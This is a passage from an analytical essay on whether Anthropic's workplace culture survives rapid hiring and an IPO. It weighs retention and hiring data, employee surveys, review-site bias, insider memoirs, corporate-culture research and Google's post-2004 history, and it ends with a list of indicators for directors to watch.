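SignalFire's hiring ratios, which favor Anthropic by eight to one over OpenAI and nearly 11 to one over DeepMind, have a similar problem. Its researchers said some of the gap was to be expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. A difference in size can produce a lopsided ratio even if two employers are equally attractive. If a company with 3,000 engineers and another with 1,000 each lost 2% of them to the other, 60 people would move one way and 20 the other.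 It is unclear how far SignalFire adjusted for size.

SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) adds that 88% of candidates offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted, as did 95% of those offered sales and related jobs. These rates are high, but candidates haven't yet experienced the culture when they decide, so they are judging its reputation, along with the pay. Technical candidates may accept slightly less often because they have more offers to choose from.

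The mix of jobs has changed too. SignalFire's 2026 report found that the organisation charts of six leading AI companies, including Anthropic, were becoming more like those of big technology companies. On average, 9.2% of their staff worked in human resources and recruiting, a higher share than at the established giants. If Anthropic matches that average, it has nearly 490 people in those jobs, far more than the 300 Pasricha once counted in the whole company. Professional recruiters and managers now pass on much of the culture, which the founders once did themselves. They may do it well, but newcomers will learn about the mission from people who never worked closely with the founders.

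### Surveys and reviews

Anthropic runs internal surveys, as Amodei told Patel, but does not seem to publish their results on morale or trust in its leaders. A director can ask to see the results, and should ask for them broken down by when employees joined.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 90% of staff trusted the leadership in February and 82% do now.

| Possible cause | Trust among 2,500 earlier staff | Trust among 2,800 newer staff | Company average |
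| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers have doubts | 90% | 75% | 82% |
| Earlier staff have lost faith | 73% | 90% | 82% |

If newcomers have doubts, Anthropic should look at its hiring and onboarding. Better onboarding won't help if earlier staff have lost faith, because they have probably seen something they dislike.

New hires can also inflate the average. In *The Relationship Between Employee Job Change and Job Satisfaction* (2005), Wendy Boswell, John Boudreau and Jan Tichý reported that senior managers' satisfaction, tracked over five years, jumped when they moved to a new job and then declined. They called this pattern the honeymoon and hangover. More than half of Anthropic's staff have been there for nine months or less, so many of them may still be in the honeymoon. Results could fall in 2027 simply because hiring slowed and people got used to the place.

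Outsiders have to rely on Blind and on review sites such as Glassdoor, where employees rate their companies anonymously. Employees decide for themselves whether to post, which can skew the ratings. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* (Marinescu et al., 2021) found that people who volunteered a review gave more extreme ratings than people who wrote one to gain access to the site. Companies can also ask satisfied employees to post. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* identified more than 400 companies with unusually large one-month jumps in the number of Glassdoor reviews, and the reviews posted during those jumps were disproportionately favourable.

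An overall star rating would be a particularly poor measure of Anthropic's culture, because a reviewer with $10 million in shares may give the company five stars even if its meetings are dreadful. The written comments are more useful, especially if the same complaint becomes more common over time. In *Toxic Culture Is Driving the Great Resignation* (2022), Donald Sull, Charles Sull and Ben Zweig combined 34 million online career profiles with more than a million Glassdoor reviews. They found that a toxic culture, which included disrespect and unethical behaviour, was about ten times as good as pay at predicting which large companies lost more staff than others in their industry. But few of those employees stood to lose a fortune by quitting. Anthropic's employees could, so they might complain about disrespect in reviews long before they resigned over it.

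### Accounts from inside

Ivan Vendrov's memoir is a useful record of what Anthropic was like before it became rich. He held a junior job there from late 2022 until May 2023, and when he started, about forty people shared a cramped San Francisco office. At one lunch, someone said they had all come because they worried about existential risk. A colleague answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it, and after an awkward pause they changed the subject.

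On another occasion the company brought in a chef to serve unlimited sushi. The next day a co-founder complained on Slack that it set the wrong tone, and said he would have preferred rice and beans. The story suggests that the early leaders took even small temptations seriously. But the lunch conversation is a reason not to idealize that period. If some people at a company of forty were already there mainly for the technology, finding such people among 5,300 doesn't prove that the culture has declined.

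Vendrov also found the leadership "very responsive to criticism", yet he could never win an argument about the company's direction. When he told his manager that he wasn't working on projects he cared about, the manager advised him to work more hours to fit them in. He would have counted as satisfied in a survey about whether leaders listened, so detecting his problem would have required a question about whether anything changed after he spoke.

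Vendrov says he wrote down very little at the time, and that his account reconstructs conversations from memory and alters some personal details. He adds that it over-represents emotionally intense moments because he remembers those best, and that he has very little idea what happens at Anthropic now.

Mello's note is more recent and describes a happier relationship with the company. In two years, Mello had seen it grow "without losing the culture and values that keep us unique and weird". But Mello left burnt out, and blamed a lack of work-life balance and the strain of the industry's effects on the world, including lost jobs and data centre construction. Farewell messages to colleagues tend to be kind, so Mello's criticism deserves more weight than the praise. The criticism also echoes Vendrov's story from three years earlier. Two people are too few to prove that Anthropic overworks its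 staff, but work habits are part of a culture, and Amodei does not mention overwork when he describes what he is trying to protect.

Mrinank Sharma praised the culture's "considerable kindness" in the resignation letter he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*. Amodei wants colleagues who trust one another and don't fight, and the letter suggests he has had some success. Kindness among colleagues doesn't prevent a company from building AI too quickly, however. *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (Wong, 2026), a report in *The Atlantic*, portrayed a company that was "shouting about AI's dangers" but could not bring itself to slow down.

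Wong published it on 28 January, two weeks before Amodei's interview and four weeks before Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training. The withdrawal strengthened his case, but his charge is about the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its actions. A company can be at war with itself in that way while its staff get along very well. More than half of the current employees have joined since he wrote, some of them presumably after reading criticism like his.

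### What predicts a healthy culture

On the day of the IPO, Daniela Amodei said at the Nasdaq that Anthropic differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture, according to Nolan. Research gives little reason to rely on such statements. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales examined the websites of S&P 500 companies for *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015). About 85% had a section on their culture, 80% listed innovation among their values and 70% listed integrity or respect. The values a company advertised had no detectable relationship with its performance.

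Companies tended to be more productive and profitable when their employees agreed more strongly that management's actions match its words and that management is honest and ethical in business. The researchers took these two statements from surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers, and combined them into a measure of integrity. A rise of one standard deviation in integrity, roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth, was associated with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in the company's market value relative to its assets. That association is modest, and the causation might run the other way, since staff may think better of managers who are doing well.

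Guiso and his co-authors also found that listed companies scored lower on integrity than unlisted ones. They suggested that investors reward results they can measure, so managers are tempted to break promises when doing so improves those results. The finding should worry Anthropic, but listed and unlisted companies differ in many ways, and statistical adjustments may not account for all of them. The companies had also applied to appear on a list of good employers, so the worst employers were probably missing from the sample. Bernstein's study of inventors is a fairer test of the effect of listing because it compared companies that had all filed for an IPO, but it measured patents and departures rather than integrity.

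Standard measures of corporate governance made little difference to integrity in their data, but Anthropic's founder control and its trust are too unusual for that result to be strong evidence about the company. Jillian Grennan's working paper *A Corporate Culture Channel* is somewhat encouraging for Anthropic. Grennan measured culture using employees' online reviews and found that when shareholders gained power over managers, companies put more emphasis on results and less on integrity and collaboration. Anthropic's founders have kept that power away from outside shareholders.

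Grennan worked with John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal on a much broader survey of executives at 1,348 North American companies, *Corporate Culture: Evidence from the Field* (2022). More than half ranked culture among the top three influences on their company's value, and 92% thought improving it would raise that value. Only 16% thought their culture was where it should be. Many blamed leaders for spending too little time on culture, a criticism that doesn't apply to Amodei.

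These are executives' opinions, and people who run companies may overrate the part of the job that depends on them. The 16% is still a helpful benchmark for Anthropic. Most executives would not call their own company's culture a success, so a chief executive who does should have unusually good evidence. The Stanford study of start-ups, with its 11 companies founded on commitment, provides little such evidence, and none of this research covers a company that doubled its staff in nine months.

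### Google after 2004

The obvious precedent is Google, which went public in August 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told investors that it was "not a conventional company" and that they did not intend it to become one. They promised to accept lower short-term profits for long-term aims, adopted the motto "Don't be evil", and gave themselves extra voting power through shares with ten votes each. Google grew from 3,021 employees at the end of 2004 to 10,674 two years later, about half the multiple that Mello's figure implies for Anthropic over two years.

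For a long time much of Google's culture survived. In 2010 the company stopped censoring its Chinese search results and lost most of its search business in China as a result. The founders kept taking questions from staff at a weekly meeting called TGIF. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google agreed not to renew it. It then published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

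By then trust was already weakening. Bloomberg reported that in Google's annual staff survey, 74% of employees were confident that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and his team could lead the company well in the future, down from 92% a year earlier. Many companies would be pleased with 74%, and you could see the problem only by comparing it with the previous year's score. Late in 2019 Pichai cut the weekly meeting to once a month and limited it to products and business. He told staff that people were leaking the discussions, and that only about a quarter of employees watched in a given week, down from 80% a decade earlier. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

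Page and Brin held less than half the votes straight after the IPO, but they had a majority by the time Google cut the meeting and dropped the pledge, so outside shareholders could not have outvoted them on either decision. Google had also grown past 100,000 people and entered many new businesses by 2019, so nobody can say how much the stock market contributed to either change. The weekly meeting ended fifteen years after the IPO, and someone who judged Google's culture in its first few months as a listed company would have found little wrong.

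Anthropic may change faster than Google did, because it is growing faster and its staff are already far richer. Its fortnightly talk is similar enough to Google's old meeting for the same test to apply. Amodei says a large fraction of the company attends, and a director could easily find out what the fraction is and whether it is falling.

### Signs to watch for

- **Retention by year of joining.** The people who joined in 2024 and 2025 matter most, since SignalFire's 80% leaves them out. A wave of departures just after their shares vest would suggest that money had been keeping them.
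- **Trust by length of service.** If earlier staff trust the leadership less than they did a year ago, the honeymoon effect can't be the explanation.
- **Attendance at Amodei's talk**, along with its frequency and subjects. Google lost most of its audience before it cut the meeting.
- **Offers refused and engineers lost to rivals.** Anthropic will probably not keep 88% of its technical candidates forever, and a small decline might only mean that competitors are paying more. Candidates who turn it down because of what current employees told them would be a worse sign.
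- **Repeated complaints from people who don't know each other.** Overwork appears in accounts from 2023 and 2026. If reviews and leavers in several departments also describe managers who listen politely and change nothing, Vendrov's experience was not just one man's bad year.
- **Agreement that management's actions match its words.** Anthropic could put this statement in its next survey and publish the result every year, including the years when it falls.
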